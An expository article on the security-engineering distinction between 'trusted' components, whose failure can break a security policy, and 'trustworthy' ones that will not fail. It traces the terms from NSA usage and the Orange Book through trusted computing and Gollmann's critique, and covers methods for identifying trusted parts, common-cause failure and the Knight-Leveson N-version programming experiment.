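# Trusted versus trustworthy: the security distinction and its use in talk of "trusted AI"

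## What "trusted" and "trustworthy" mean in security engineering

Security engineers, who build systems to stay dependable despite malice, error and bad luck, use "trusted" and "trustworthy" to mean different things. A trusted part of a system is one whose failure can break the system's security, while a trustworthy part is one that will not fail. "Trusted" describes the part's role in the system rather than its behaviour, so a part can easily be one without the other. The difference matters for any product labelled "trusted", now including AI models, because a buyer may take the word as a promise of good behaviour.

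The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson took his definitions from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. A trusted system or component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy one won't fail. He illustrated the difference with an NSA employee who is seen in a toilet stall at Baltimore Washington International airport, selling key material (the secret data that unlocks encrypted messages) to a Chinese diplomat. Unless the agency authorised the sale, Anderson wrote, the employee is "trusted but not trustworthy". Authorisation matters because nobody can judge trustworthiness without knowing the policy. The same employee would be doing his job if the agency had sent him to plant false keys on the diplomat.

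### System, policy and failure

Much of the related vocabulary comes from dependable computing, a neighbouring field that for years studied accidents rather than attacks. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the field's standard definitions. It defines a system as anything that interacts with other things, including hardware, software, people and the physical world. A system consists of components, each of which is also a system, down to the level where the analyst chooses to stop dividing. Both a chip and a payroll department can therefore be components. The boundary of a system is also a choice. Anderson observed that vendors usually think only of the product, while a business also has to worry about its staff and customers. He knew of many systems that had a security certificate because the hardware was sound, but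 that broke badly once a particular application ran on them.

A security policy is a short statement of what the system must prevent or guarantee. Anderson's sample policy for a bank requires that credits and debits balance in every transaction and that two managers authorise any transaction over $1,000,000.

A system fails when the service it delivers departs from correct service. According to Avižienis and colleagues, this can happen because the system does not meet its specification or because the specification itself is wrong. Airport screening on 11 September 2001 failed in the second way. The screeners kept out guns and explosives, as their job required, but the rules permitted knives with blades up to three inches. A trustworthy component is therefore one that will not fail *in the way that matters*, and meeting its written specification may not be enough to ensure that.

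Electropedia, the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines a single-point failure as a system failure that results from the failure of only one item (*single-point failure*, 2015). Many trusted components are not single points of failure in this sense. If one of the bank's two managers is dishonest, the other can still refuse to sign, so a large fraud requires both. Such arrangements work only as long as the parts fail separately. Fred Schneider, in *Putting Trust in Security Engineering*, gives the example of a cash machine that requires both a card and a PIN. A thief who steals the wallet gets only the card, but Schneider notes in a footnote that a kidnapper usually gets both. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several components fail at once because they share a weakness.

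### Trust as accepted dependence

The NSA's definition seems binary, since a component either can break the policy or can't. Avižienis and colleagues start instead from dependence, which comes in degrees. System A's dependence on system B is the extent to which B's dependability affects A's. It ranges from total dependence, where any failure of B makes A fail, to none, where B cannot make A fail.

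Suppose a clinic keeps its patient records with a cloud company, under a policy with two clauses: the doctors can always reach the records, and nobody else can read them. If there is no other copy, the clinic depends entirely on the company for the first clause. If the clinic starts copying the records every night to a disk in its own cupboard, an outage at the company would cut the doctors off from at most a day's entries. The clinic now depends less on the company for the first clause, although the company has not changed. But the disk does not stop the company's staff from reading the files, and it adds another place from which records can leak. The clinic's dependence on the company therefore has to be assessed separately for each clause.

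Trust, on this account, is "accepted dependence", meaning dependence together with a judgement that this much of it is acceptable. The judgement may be explicit, even part of a contract, or it may be implicit or unthinking. It may also be unwilling, when A has no alternative to B. Anderson's *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) gives the example of a patient who has to trust a doctor because there is no other doctor on the island. But trust does not require a lack of alternatives. A bank that picks its safe from a catalogue of twenty still trusts the safe. Some definitions are therefore too narrow, such as the one in the blogger -dsr-'s *trusted, not necessarily trustworthy* (2016), which defines a "trusted system" as one we have no choice but to trust.

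If people can accept dependence without thinking about it, asking them whom they trust won't reveal much. Avižienis and colleagues propose measuring A's trust in B by the extent to which A fails to provide for B's failures. By this measure, a clinic manager who complains about the cloud company every week but never buys a backup disk trusts the company as much as a manager who never thinks about it. The measure applies only where A depends on B. The clinic has made no provision for its coffee machine failing either, but this doesn't show trust, because its records don't depend on the machine.

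The two accounts agree about most components but differ over dependences that nobody knew about. Schneider discusses Spectre, an attack on processors that run ahead of a program by guessing which instructions it will need and then undo the work if the guess was wrong. The undone work leaves traces in the cache, a small fast memory, and an attacker who can time memory accesses can work out secrets from those traces. The unstated assumption had been that programs could learn nothing about work the processor had reversed. One can say that the people who built systems on those chips unthinkingly accepted a dependence on this assumption, but "accepted" then means very little. The NSA's definition is easier to apply here because it depends only on what would happen if the component failed.

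What the 2004 account adds is a choice of remedies. When B is not dependable enough for A's purposes, someone can improve B, reduce A's dependence on it, or add some means of tolerating its failures. Benzel, Irvine and colleagues, in *Design Principles for Security* (2005), turn the underlying requirement into a rule. They put trust and trustworthiness on a single scale and require, wherever component $a$ depends on component $b$ for its security, that

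$$\text{trust}(a,b) \le \text{trustworthy}(b).$$

The rule is that nothing should be depended on more than its trustworthiness justifies. Benzel and colleagues assume that a scale of trustworthiness exists, and any ranking from low to high is enough for their purposes. Nobody can measure dependence or trustworthiness directly, so the rule is more useful as a question for a designer than as a calculation.

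### What a design assumes, what it gets and what it needs

In a 2014 message to a cryptography mailing list, Jerry Leichter distinguishes three properties. The blog Financial Cryptography republished the message as the clearest account the blogger had seen of the "doublethink" around the word "trusted". The first property is the one that the designers of a larger system assume a part has, which is one meaning of "trusted". The second is the property the part actually provides, which is what "trustworthy" means. The third is the property whose absence would cause real security problems in the larger system. Leichter connects the third with a definition that the security writer Bruce Schneier had from a contact in the "spook world", which matches the NSA's definition: a trusted system is one that can break your security.

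A property can be *assumed*, *provided* or *needed*, and as far as Leichter could see, none of the three implies any of the others. Three examples are enough to disprove all six possible implications.

The first comes from the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Introduction to Secure Systems*. A program reserves 30 characters for one field of an incoming message, because the field should never be longer. An adversary sends 250. In a language such as C, which does not check the length, the extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory and can give the adversary control of the program. The programmer assumed the field would be short, and security depended on it, but neither the assumption nor the need ensured that the sender would keep it short.

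*Trust a Few* (2026) gives the second example, a small protocol by which one party, the challenger, checks that it is talking to another, the prover. The challenger sends a fresh number, the prover signs it together with both parties' names, and the challenger verifies the signature. A cautious designer might assume that the prover's signing key is secret, that the challenger's signing key is secret, and that the number is never reused. If the prover's key is not secret, an attacker can forge the answer, and if a number is reused, an attacker can replay an old answer. The check doesn't use the challenger's key, since the challenger signs nothing. If the challenger keeps that key secret anyway, its secrecy is both assumed and provided, but the check doesn't need it.

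A hypothetical firm illustrates the remaining pair. Its accounts server stands in an unlocked room, so the safety of the accounts depends on the night cleaner not plugging anything into the server. The cleaner never touches it, and no one at the firm has ever thought about the risk. The property is needed and provided, but not assumed.

One objection to that third example is that Schneider speaks of implicit assumptions, and in that sense the firm did assume something about the cleaner, by default. Everything a system needs would then count as assumed, and one of the six implications would hold after all. Leichter, though, writes about what a system assumes "as part of its design process", which suggests something the designers had in mind. This narrower reading is also more useful, because it lets us say that the designers missed something.

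Whether a component will fail is a matter of fact, regardless of who knows it. Writers differ on whether the definition of "trustworthy" should also require evidence. Benzel and colleagues call a component trustworthy if its behaviour *demonstrably* complies with its stated function, while Anderson requires only that it won't fail. It is cleaner to leave evidence out of the definition. A component is then trustworthy if it will not fail in the way that matters, and anyone who calls it trustworthy needs evidence to justify the claim.

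### The four combinations

A component may be trusted or not, and trustworthy or not, so there are four cases. An example in Anderson's FAQ can be extended to cover all four. The policy in the example is that a patient's medical records stay private.

- **Trusted and trustworthy:** the patient's own doctor, who holds the records and keeps them to herself.
- **Trusted but not trustworthy:** the receptionist, who can open the same records and talks about them in the pub.
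- **Trustworthy but not trusted:** an equally discreet doctor in another town, who has never seen them.
- **Neither:** a stranger who would happily sell the records to a newspaper but has no way of getting them.

Anderson uses himself as an example of an outsider. He cannot break the policy, whatever he feels about the patient, because he does not have the records. An outsider who took a job at the front desk would immediately become trusted, even though his character had not changed.

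Only the receptionist can be expected to break the policy, because the stranger is inclined to but lacks access, and the two doctors are not inclined to. The receptionist's case is worse because a breach tends to stay hidden. If trust is measured by how little people prepare for a component's failure, then the more they trust it, the less there is to catch that failure. Insiders are also hard to spot because, as LibreTexts notes, their actions look legitimate. A spy whom the system wrongly lets in will not report the error, unlike a user it wrongly locks out.

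John Walker, a US Navy radioman, was a real counterpart of the man in the toilet stall. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), he held a top secret cryptographic clearance and had passed the Personnel Reliability Program, a psychological evaluation for people with access to nuclear weapons. His efficiency reports were uniformly excellent. In October 1967 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with the following month's settings for an American cipher machine, and he spied for about 18 years. At one point he forged papers showing that his clearance had been renewed. There is no sign that counterintelligence knew of his network until his former wife went to the FBI. The Navy's checks may have been right when it made them, since he passed the evaluation years before he first approached the Soviets, but the Navy continued to trust him after he had stopped being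 trustworthy.

A person can also remain trusted after leaving the job that gave them that status. Jareh Dalke worked at the NSA from 6 June to 1 July 2022. He kept top secret documents when he left, so their secrecy still depended on him. In August and September, he sent excerpts from them to an FBI employee he believed was a Russian agent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 21 Years in Prison* reports a sentence of 262 months.

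The discreet doctor in the next town is harmless because no failure of hers can reach the records. The same is true of machinery, and Benzel and colleagues expressly allow what they call overly trustworthy components, which a designer might choose because they happen to be available. Rigorous development costs more, however, and the extra quality may be wasted. This reasoning depends on correctly identifying the component as untrusted, and LibreTexts warns that there is no simple procedure for telling whether a given module belongs to the trusted computing base, the collection of modules that must work correctly for the system to be secure. For example, a module with no special privileges may still control which customers can access a web service.

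### The everyday word

In ordinary English, calling a friend "trusted" is usually praise, meaning that the friend has proved reliable. But Leichter points out that the word can also record only that someone relied on the friend, as in "I was devastated when my trusted friend cheated me." When an engineer marks a component "trusted" on a diagram, the label is close to a warning, because it shows where a failure would do harm.

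Security engineers do not all use "trust" in the same way. For Schneider, to trust a component is to assert a belief that it will behave as expected despite attacks or failures. The person who relies on the component must hold that belief. In this sense nobody trusted the cleaner in the unlocked room, because nobody had any belief about him, although he was trusted from his first shift in the NSA's sense.

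The word also causes trouble when access is withheld. Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, describes partners in a research project who give each other access only to the files the project needs. They are applying the need-to-know principle, but once people call those with access "trusted", those without it may conclude that someone doubts their honesty. Gollmann defines trusted components as "those that can hurt you". He expects a general audience to give "trusted" its ordinary meaning instead, and he would prefer that security engineers use a more exact word where one is available.

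## How "trusted" came to mean both relied upon and reliable

Gollmann traces the technical use of "trusted" to the 1970s, when it referred to an exemption. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a research corporation working for the US Air Force, wrote a mathematical model of a computer that holds documents at several classification levels. According to the National Academies' *Appendix F Glossary*, the model aims to prevent information from flowing to an object with a lower or non-comparable classification.

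In the model, a subject is a running program that acts for a user, and an object is a file or anything else that holds data. Every ordinary subject must follow two rules, which no user can waive. It may read only objects at or below its own level, and it may write only to objects at or above that level. The write rule is called the "*-property", pronounced "star property".

The writing rule is meant to stop Trojan horses, programs that do something useful while secretly abusing the permissions of whoever runs them. Suppose a general with top secret clearance runs a calendar program with hidden code in it. The code can read top secret files because the general can, but the writing rule stops it from copying them into an unclassified file for an outsider to collect.

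The rule also blocks legitimate work. A program that strips the secret paragraphs out of a report and saves the rest as unclassified has to write to a lower level. The model therefore exempts some subjects from the *-property and calls them trusted subjects. Untrusted subjects are those the rule still binds. *A Security Domain Model for Implementing Trusted Subject Behaviors* (Shaffer, Auguston and colleagues, 2008) describes trusted subjects as having privileges that ordinary subjects lack, and adds that they are "trusted not to conduct malicious activity". Exempting a subject gives it the privileges, but gives the system's owners no evidence of the good conduct they hope for.

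The other sense, "reliable", may be almost as old. The National Academies' glossary also describes Biba's 1975 model for protecting the integrity of data, in which no subject may depend on a less trusted object. This rule makes sense only if "less trusted" means less safe to rely on, rather than having fewer exemptions. But the glossary dates from 1991, so the wording may not be Biba's own.

### The Orange Book's two definitions

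In November 1979 MITRE published a specification that defined a trusted computing base as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system". According to the specification, traditional methods of software production had failed to give systems adequate, verifiably correct protection, however good the developers' intentions. But its definition covers all the access control mechanisms, including any that don't work.

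The US Department of Defense (1985) adopted the term in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. The criteria, first published in 1983, set the standards by which government evaluators rated commercial computer systems. Three entries in the glossary are best read together.

| Term | What makes something count | Sense of "trusted" |
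|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing base | It comprises the protection mechanisms responsible for enforcing the security policy | Relied upon |
| Trusted software | It is the software portion of a trusted computing base | Relied upon |
| Trusted computer system | It has sufficient integrity measures to process a range of sensitive or classified information simultaneously | Reliable |

Even a carelessly written operating system has a trusted computing base, because something in it enforces the policy, however badly. Its access control code is trusted software. But the computer as a whole is not a trusted computer system, because its safeguards are not sufficient for the job. So, read literally, the glossary allows an untrusted computer to run trusted software. The National Computer Security Center's *Glossary of Computer Security Terms* (1988) later replaced "integrity measures" with "assurance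 measures" in the definition of a trusted system, which ties that definition even more closely to evidence.

The two senses also lead to opposite goals. An engineer who uses "trusted" for a role wants as little of the system as possible to be trusted. The Orange Book's stricter ratings require designers to keep any module that is not critical to protection out of the trusted computing base. A buyer who uses the word for a rating wants as much trust as the budget allows. Both uses appear in one sentence of the preface, which states that most components of the best "trusted products" can be "completely untrusted". This is high praise, because it means that the products' reference monitor, the mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to access data, is strong enough that the other components can misbehave without breaking the policy. *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a summary of the changes between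 the two editions, shows that the department added this sentence in 1985.

Using one word for both senses was understandable. The department wanted evaluators to examine the parts that security relied on, and when an evaluation succeeded, both senses applied to the same machine. The Orange Book's preface offers users a yardstick for "the degree of trust that can be placed in computer systems", where "can" means "can safely". Butler Lampson uses the word in a similar way in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* when he asks whether a system can "be trusted" to carry out a policy once someone has set it. The confusion begins when somebody shortens "can be trusted", which means trustworthy, to "is trusted", which can also describe an untrustworthy system. The Orange Book had a safer expression available, since it explains that "trusted computing base" is its name for the "security-relevant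 portions" of a system.

Evaluators and defence contractors could learn these conventions, but other people had less reason to. The National Research Council's *Appendix A The Orange Book* (1991) observed that the book's definitions did not use the usual vocabulary of general information processing. Familiarity with the book was uneven among manufacturers, managers, auditors, insurers and users. The council thought the book could be only an interim step in writing down good practice. The American standards institute, NIST, now keeps it for historical purposes only, but its vocabulary is still in use.

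### A glossary that recommends both senses

In *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, Shirey (2007) tried to make the vocabulary consistent for people who write Internet standards. He asked them to use one term for each concept and to use words in their plainest dictionary sense. His recommendations were his own, not an official position of the Internet's standards body. They are still good evidence of how far the word "trusted" had spread, because he was trying to be consistent and could not manage it with that word.

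Shirey defines a *trusted process* by its role, as one whose privileges let it affect security, so that it can violate the policy through error or malice. Shirey's two definitions of *trusted system* don't depend on role. The first is the 1988 wording about sufficient assurance. The second describes a system that does what its design and policy require, and nothing else, despite accidents, mistakes and attacks. Shirey credits the second to *Trust in Cyberspace* (1998), a report by the National Research Council's Committee on Information Systems Trustworthiness. Fred Schneider, who chaired the committee, admits in the preface that the title is deliberately ambiguous. Readers can take "trust" as a noun, meaning confidence or reliance, or as a verb, meaning to believe.

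Shirey separately defines a *trustworthy system* as one that "not only is trusted" but also warrants the trust, because someone can validate its behaviour convincingly, for example by formal analysis or code review. How much this adds depends on which "trusted" he means. If a trusted system already works as required despite attacks, the definition adds only proof. If "trusted" means that the system's privileges let it do harm, the definition adds reliability as well as proof. His entry for *trust* suggests a third reading. It defines trust as a feeling of certainty, "sometimes based on inconclusive evidence", that a system will not fail or that it meets its specifications. A trustworthy system would then be one about which that feeling is justified.

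In the same entry, Shirey reports a scheme by Gasser, an earlier writer on computer security, that sorts a system's components into three classes.

- **Trusted:** the component enforces the security policy on other components, and security depends on its working flawlessly.
- **Benign:** the component does not enforce the policy but has sensitive permissions. Designers assume that any violation it commits will be accidental and is unlikely to affect the system's overall security.
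- **Untrusted:** the component's origin is unknown or suspicious, so designers must treat it as deliberately malicious.

The scheme helps a designer decide how much suspicion each component deserves, but it does not sort components by a single property. It classes a component as trusted because of its job and as untrusted because of where it came from, so an access control module from an unknown supplier seems to belong in both classes. The benign class is also confusing, because designers trust its components but may not call them trusted. Shirey explains that a benign component "must be trusted not to intentionally violate security policy". Such a component may well be trusted by the NSA's definition, since an accident can break a policy just as malice can.

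The entry for *untrusted process* causes the most serious difficulty because it gives the term two senses. In the first, an untrusted process is a component that cannot affect security whatever it does, perhaps because a security kernel (the core software that enforces access rules) confines it. In the second, it is a component that nobody has examined against the policy, so designers must assume it might try to get round the safeguards. Many programs fit both senses, such as a free game from the Internet that runs in a sealed-off part of the machine. But a printer driver that nobody has examined and that runs with full control of the computer is untrusted only in the second sense. By Shirey's definition it is also a trusted process, because its privileges let it violate the policy. An administrator who takes "untrusted" to mean "harmless" will leave this dangerous program alone.

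Shirey marked each definition as recommended or not, and he recommended both senses of "trusted", so he can't defend them as just a record of how people talk, as a dictionary could. He did see the problem with "trusted key". He discouraged writers from using that term without a definition, because it could mean a public key that a user relies on or a secret key that people believe is still secret.

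### Roots of trust

By then a group of companies had applied the word "trusted" to hardware. The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance began in 1999, amid worries about the security of personal computers on the Internet, and later became the Trusted Computing Group. According to Gollmann, it first aimed to make the Web safer for people browsing it. Its stated aim later became helping users protect data, passwords and keys from software attacks and physical theft.

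The Group's design rests on "roots of trust". Its 2004 glossary, which Gollmann quotes, describes these as components that must always behave as expected because nobody can detect their misbehavior. In a simplified example, a computer records a fingerprint of each program it loads while starting up, and a chip signs the list so that a distant company can check what is running. This check is called attestation. If the code that takes the first fingerprint records a false one, the list will still look normal, the signature will still be valid, and the company will have nothing else to compare the list with. That code is a trusted component in the strict sense, and the glossary's "must" expresses a requirement that the code might not meet.

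The glossary adds that the full set of roots makes it possible to describe the characteristics of a platform "that affect the trustworthiness of the platform". Gollmann objects that this leaps from trusted components to trustworthy platforms and destroys a distinction that earlier writers had drawn with care. He is right about the effect, but the sentence is more modest than his complaint suggests, because a description of those characteristics can be unflattering. For example, attestation might show that a machine is running version 4 of a program, but finding out whether version 4 has a security hole requires separate evidence about the program. A reader who has just met "roots of trust" on a "trusted platform" is unlikely to notice this limitation.

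The best-known critics of trusted computing cared less about evidence than about whom the machine would serve. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing" because it could let software and media companies control what a computer did against its owner's wishes. Ross Anderson similarly complained in his FAQ on the subject that a vendor could rely on the machine to enforce the vendor's rules on the owner. He was also amused that this use of "trusted" matched the NSA's definition.

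The Group responded by defining trust in a device as the expectation that it will behave in a particular way for a particular purpose. This definition is coherent, and it does not imply that the purpose is good. But it does not answer Stallman, who accepted that the machines would behave as somebody expected and was asking who that was.

The dispute becomes clearer once each side states its security policy. If a film company's policy is that nobody copies its films, a chip that reliably prevents copying is trustworthy under that policy, and the computer's owner is the adversary. If the owner's policy is that nobody else decides which files she can open, the same chip may break that policy even when it works perfectly. If the policy is that a thief who steals her laptop cannot read her passwords, she and the Trusted Computing Group want the same thing. The term "trusted computing" doesn't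 specify a policy, so each side could supply its own.

### Gollmann's case against the word

Gollmann proposes using the word much less. He does not object to it in studies of user psychology, where researchers ask how willing people are to risk money or personal data on a website, but he wants researchers in access control to state their aims without it. He writes that "TCBs [trusted computing bases] do not guarantee trust, they ask for it", and most of his examples are names that suggest a guarantee.

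Gollmann's clearest example is trusted code. Older systems gave permissions to users, while Java and Microsoft's .NET also let an administrator give permissions directly to a piece of code. Programmers came to call code with many privileges "trusted", code with very few "untrusted", and code in between "semi-trusted". An attacker who finds a flaw in fully privileged code may be able to take over the whole machine, while the same flaw in code with few privileges does much less damage. The label "trusted" therefore fits the old definition exactly, but it also suggests that the code can be trusted. Gollmann adds that the label may suggest the code was given its privileges because it had proved reliable. But an administrator may have granted them only because the program would not run otherwise.

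"Trust management" caused similar confusion among researchers. In the 1990s Matt Blaze and others used the phrase for decentralised access control, in which signed certificates from several authorities could together determine whether a request was granted. Their early papers did not define trust, because they did not need to. Later researchers took the name literally, assumed that such systems managed trust, and added their own ideas of trust. Joan Feigenbaum, one of the originators, called "trust management" an "incredibly vague and provocative term".

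Gollmann concedes that a research field may use "trust" to mean whatever it likes, provided that everyone in the field knows what the word means. Security doesn't meet that condition, although its engineers could point to a definition that is decades old. The Orange Book uses the word in two senses in one glossary, and Shirey, who set out to standardise the language, recommended two incompatible meanings of "untrusted process". If specialists can't keep the senses apart, buyers of "trusted" products, including those sold as "trusted AI", are unlikely to do so.

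The harder objection is that a replacement for "trusted" has to fit everything the word now describes. "Privileged code" is an accurate and neutral term for trusted code, but "privileged" doesn't fit all trusted components. Some can break a policy without any special privilege, such as the web service module that decides which customers get in. "Security-relevant", the Orange Book's own phrase, comes closer, though it doesn't make clear whether the component could break the policy or merely has something to do with it. Gollmann regards "trust" as a placeholder that lets researchers keep discussing a problem until they understand it well enough to name it properly. He also recognizes that placeholders can last a long time. The asterisk in Bell and LaPadula's "*-property" was one too, and it was still there when he wrote, more than thirty years later.

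## How to find the components a system trusts

If a trusted part is one whose failure can break the policy, an engineer can look for trusted parts by considering what would happen if each part failed. Wagner, in *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, uses this test to define the trusted computing base, which must be large enough that nothing outside it can violate security. Anyone who wants to leave a part out must therefore show that it can't violate security. The procedure for finding trusted parts has five steps.

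1. Write down the security policy.
2. List every part of the system, including people, suppliers and the channels through which updates arrive.
3. Suppose that each part fails, first by accident and then because an adversary controls it.
4. Ask whether the policy still holds. If it doesn't, mark the part as trusted.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for whatever the trusted parts depend on.

The first step is to identify the security policy, because which components are trusted depends on it. Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* describes an office network whose policy lets its machines browse the Web but use no other Internet service, and allows no connections from outside. Lampson counts only the firewall, the device that filters traffic at the network's edge, as trusted. If the policy also forbids running downloaded software, the browsers become trusted too, even though they haven't changed.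 Wagner's notes suggest that more than the firewall is trusted even under the first policy. A firewall protects a network only if all outside traffic passes through it, so he also counts the network's layout, its routing and the controls on its access points.

People listing the components a system trusts tend to remember the machines and forget the rest. Avižienis and colleagues' inventory of a system's surroundings makes a good checklist. For a system in use, it covers administrators, users, outside providers, intruders, and infrastructure such as power, cooling, communication links and time signals. For a system in development, it covers the developers, their tools, and the production and test facilities. Maintenance counts as development, so the people and tools that produce updates stay on the list as long as updates continue. Settings belong on it too. Lampson mentions a large company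 where more than half of the database servers had a blank administrator password, so even flawless software would not have protected those servers.

### The procedure applied to a school

Suppose a school keeps its pupils' records on a server. Staff log in from their laptops using SSH, a program for controlling a remote computer over an encrypted connection, and an outside company stores a weekly backup. The school's policy is that only staff can read the records.

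| Part | Fails by accident | Fails by malice | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH program on the server | A bug lets a stranger in | A hidden back door lets a stranger in | Yes |
| Update channel | Updates stop arriving | A doctored update lets a stranger in | Yes |
| Backup company | It loses a readable disk | It reads the disk | Yes |
| Web browser on the server, with no special privileges | It crashes | It tries to open the records, and the operating system refuses | No |
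| Power supply | The server goes dark | The server goes dark | No |

The update channel shows why step 3 includes two kinds of failure. If the channel breaks down by accident, the server keeps running last week's software, and the records stay private at least until someone finds a vulnerability in that software. An adversary who controls the channel can break the policy the same night. Neither kind of failure in the power supply would break this policy. But if the school also promised that staff could always reach the records, a power cut would break that promise.

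The browser is harmless only because the operating system keeps it away from the records. The operating system is therefore trusted, and so is the processor that runs it. Step 5 then leads to the company that writes the operating system, the secret key with which it signs updates, the employees who can use that key, and their tools. Neumann (2004), in *Principled Assuredly Trustworthy Composable Architectures*, paraphrases the computer scientist Leslie Lamport's remark that in a distributed system, you have to trust components you may not know exist.

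The search has to stop somewhere, and the school can sensibly stop when knowing more would not change what it does. It can't inspect a chip factory, but it can record that it assumes the chips are sound. LibreTexts recommends making every such assumption explicit so that others can review it.

To show that a part is trusted, an analyst needs to find only one plausible way its failure could break the system's security. But an analyst who finds none, even after a careful search, may have missed one.

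Testing parts one at a time also misses those that break the policy only in combination, like the bank's two managers. Twenty parts make 190 pairs, which is too many to study closely, so an analyst might begin with parts that share a supplier, password or building.

### Why fewer trusted parts are better

Suppose that any one of $n$ parts can break the policy, and that part $i$ fails in a given year with probability $p_i$. The policy survives the year only if every part does. If the parts fail independently, the probability that the policy breaks is

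$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If four parts each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.99^4$, or about 3.9%. With twenty such parts, it is about 18%. For the four parts, assuming independence gives close to the worst case, because the chance would be 4% if no two ever failed in the same year and 1% if they always failed together.

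A short list of trusted components is better according to the formula, and it is also easier to check. Wagner cites an industry rate of one to five defects per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a trusted base of 100,000 lines has between 100 and 500 defects. He notes that all of Windows XP's roughly 40 million lines were in its trusted base, which would mean at least 40,000 defects. Most of them might not affect security, but someone would have to work out which ones do.

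Trusted components also have to work with one another. In the NIST publication *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems*, Ross, Winstead and McEvilley (2022) argue that having fewer of them generally means fewer trust relationships to analyse. They add that trusted components usually cost more to build because they need more rigorous engineering. A large trusted base is also hard to change. LibreTexts points out that ordinary users should not alter anything in it, so the whole system can develop only as fast as a few authorised people can work.

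Wagner illustrates the savings and their drawbacks with an archive that must keep a copy of every email government officials send. Nobody should be able to destroy a message once the archive has it. One design saves the copies on each official's computer. Its trusted base includes the email program, operating system and administrators of every government machine, because any of them could delete a copy.

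A second design prints each message on a continuous roll of paper in a locked room. A ratchet lets the roll turn only one way, so the printer cannot overwrite anything. The trusted base shrinks to the ratchet and the room's physical security. But the archive needs a vast amount of paper, and nobody can search it by keyword. Wagner settles on a third design, a separate computer that accepts new messages and never overwrites or deletes old ones. The trusted base then includes an operating system, a file system and some administrators again, but only those of one machine.

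Shortening the list of trusted components helps only if the parts left out cannot break the policy. If a designer redraws the boundary around a small, well-tested module, but the operating system beneath it can still change the module's memory, the list is shorter but the system is no safer. *Fundamental Trustworthiness Principles* makes a similar point, that some complexity is intrinsic and designers have to manage it rather than pretend to have avoided it.

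### Redundancy and shared causes

When a designer can't remove a trusted part, another option is to add a second one that does the same job. Suppose a factory employs two inspectors, each of whom misses 10% of faults, and a fault gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, both miss $0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1% of faults, a tenth of what one inspector would miss alone.

Unlike the calculation for four parts, this one depends heavily on independence. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, note that shared causes can undo the effect of redundancy, and credit the nuclear industry with leading the development of ways to analyse them. The simplest is the beta-factor model. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes it as an approximation that attributes a fraction $\beta$ of a component's failures to common causes and the rest to causes of its own. Typical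 common causes are vibration, temperature, miscalibration and poor maintenance. Applied to two inspectors who each miss a fraction $p$, the model says that both miss about

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

If half of each inspector's misses have a shared cause, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the result is $0.05 + 0.05^2$, or about 5.3%. That is more than five times the figure for independent inspectors. A third inspector changes the second term to $0.05^3$, which lowers the total only to about 5.0%. Adding more inspectors cannot bring it below 5%, because the first term stays the same. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.1 would help far more, lowering the total for two inspectors to about 1.8%.

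The model is crude. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, it assumes that a common cause makes every component in the group fail at once, whereas a real one might affect only two inspectors out of three. Somebody also has to estimate $\beta$, often from very little data. But the model is useful when an extra checker helps less than expected, because it directs attention to the causes of failure that the checkers share.

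Suppose both inspectors learned their job from the same manual, and the manual leaves out one kind of crack. The manual is then a single point of failure for that crack. It is easy to overlook because a diagram of the factory shows the two inspectors but not the manual. Step 5 of the procedure can reveal it, because the manual is on the list of what each inspector depends on. Anything else that two supposedly separate checkers both depend on deserves the same attention, such as a specification, a power supply or the person who settles their disagreements.

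Whether a second part helps depends on the policy. Two inspectors who must both approve an item let fewer bad items through, but either can hold up a good one. Adding parts can also harm secrecy. Organisations are commonly advised to run a variety of systems so that one flaw cannot bring them all down. Lampson objects that if each system has access to the same critical data, an attacker needs a flaw in only one of them. Each added system then gives the attacker another possible way to reach the data.

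### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers tried to get independent checkers through *N*-version programming, in which *N* programmers or teams work separately from one specification, the finished versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. Cost was a major obstacle, because *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. Language models have now made programs so much cheaper that people have begun experimenting with many versions again, although the lower cost doesn't make the versions independent.

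The idea came from hardware, where spare parts had worked well. But as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains, the hardware argument concerns parts that can wear out independently. A program's faults are instead mistakes in its design, and two designers can make the same mistake.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The program used radar reflections to decide whether an object was a threat that required launching an interceptor. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 randomly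 generated test cases, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version.

All 27 versions then ran on a million random cases. Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

The 27 versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such cases. On two cases, eight versions failed at once.

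About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they sometimes gave different answers at the limited precision the programs used. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault occurred at both universities, so a bad lecture at one of them can't explain the pattern. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people into the same mistakes, in which case choosing different programmers would not remove the shared cause.

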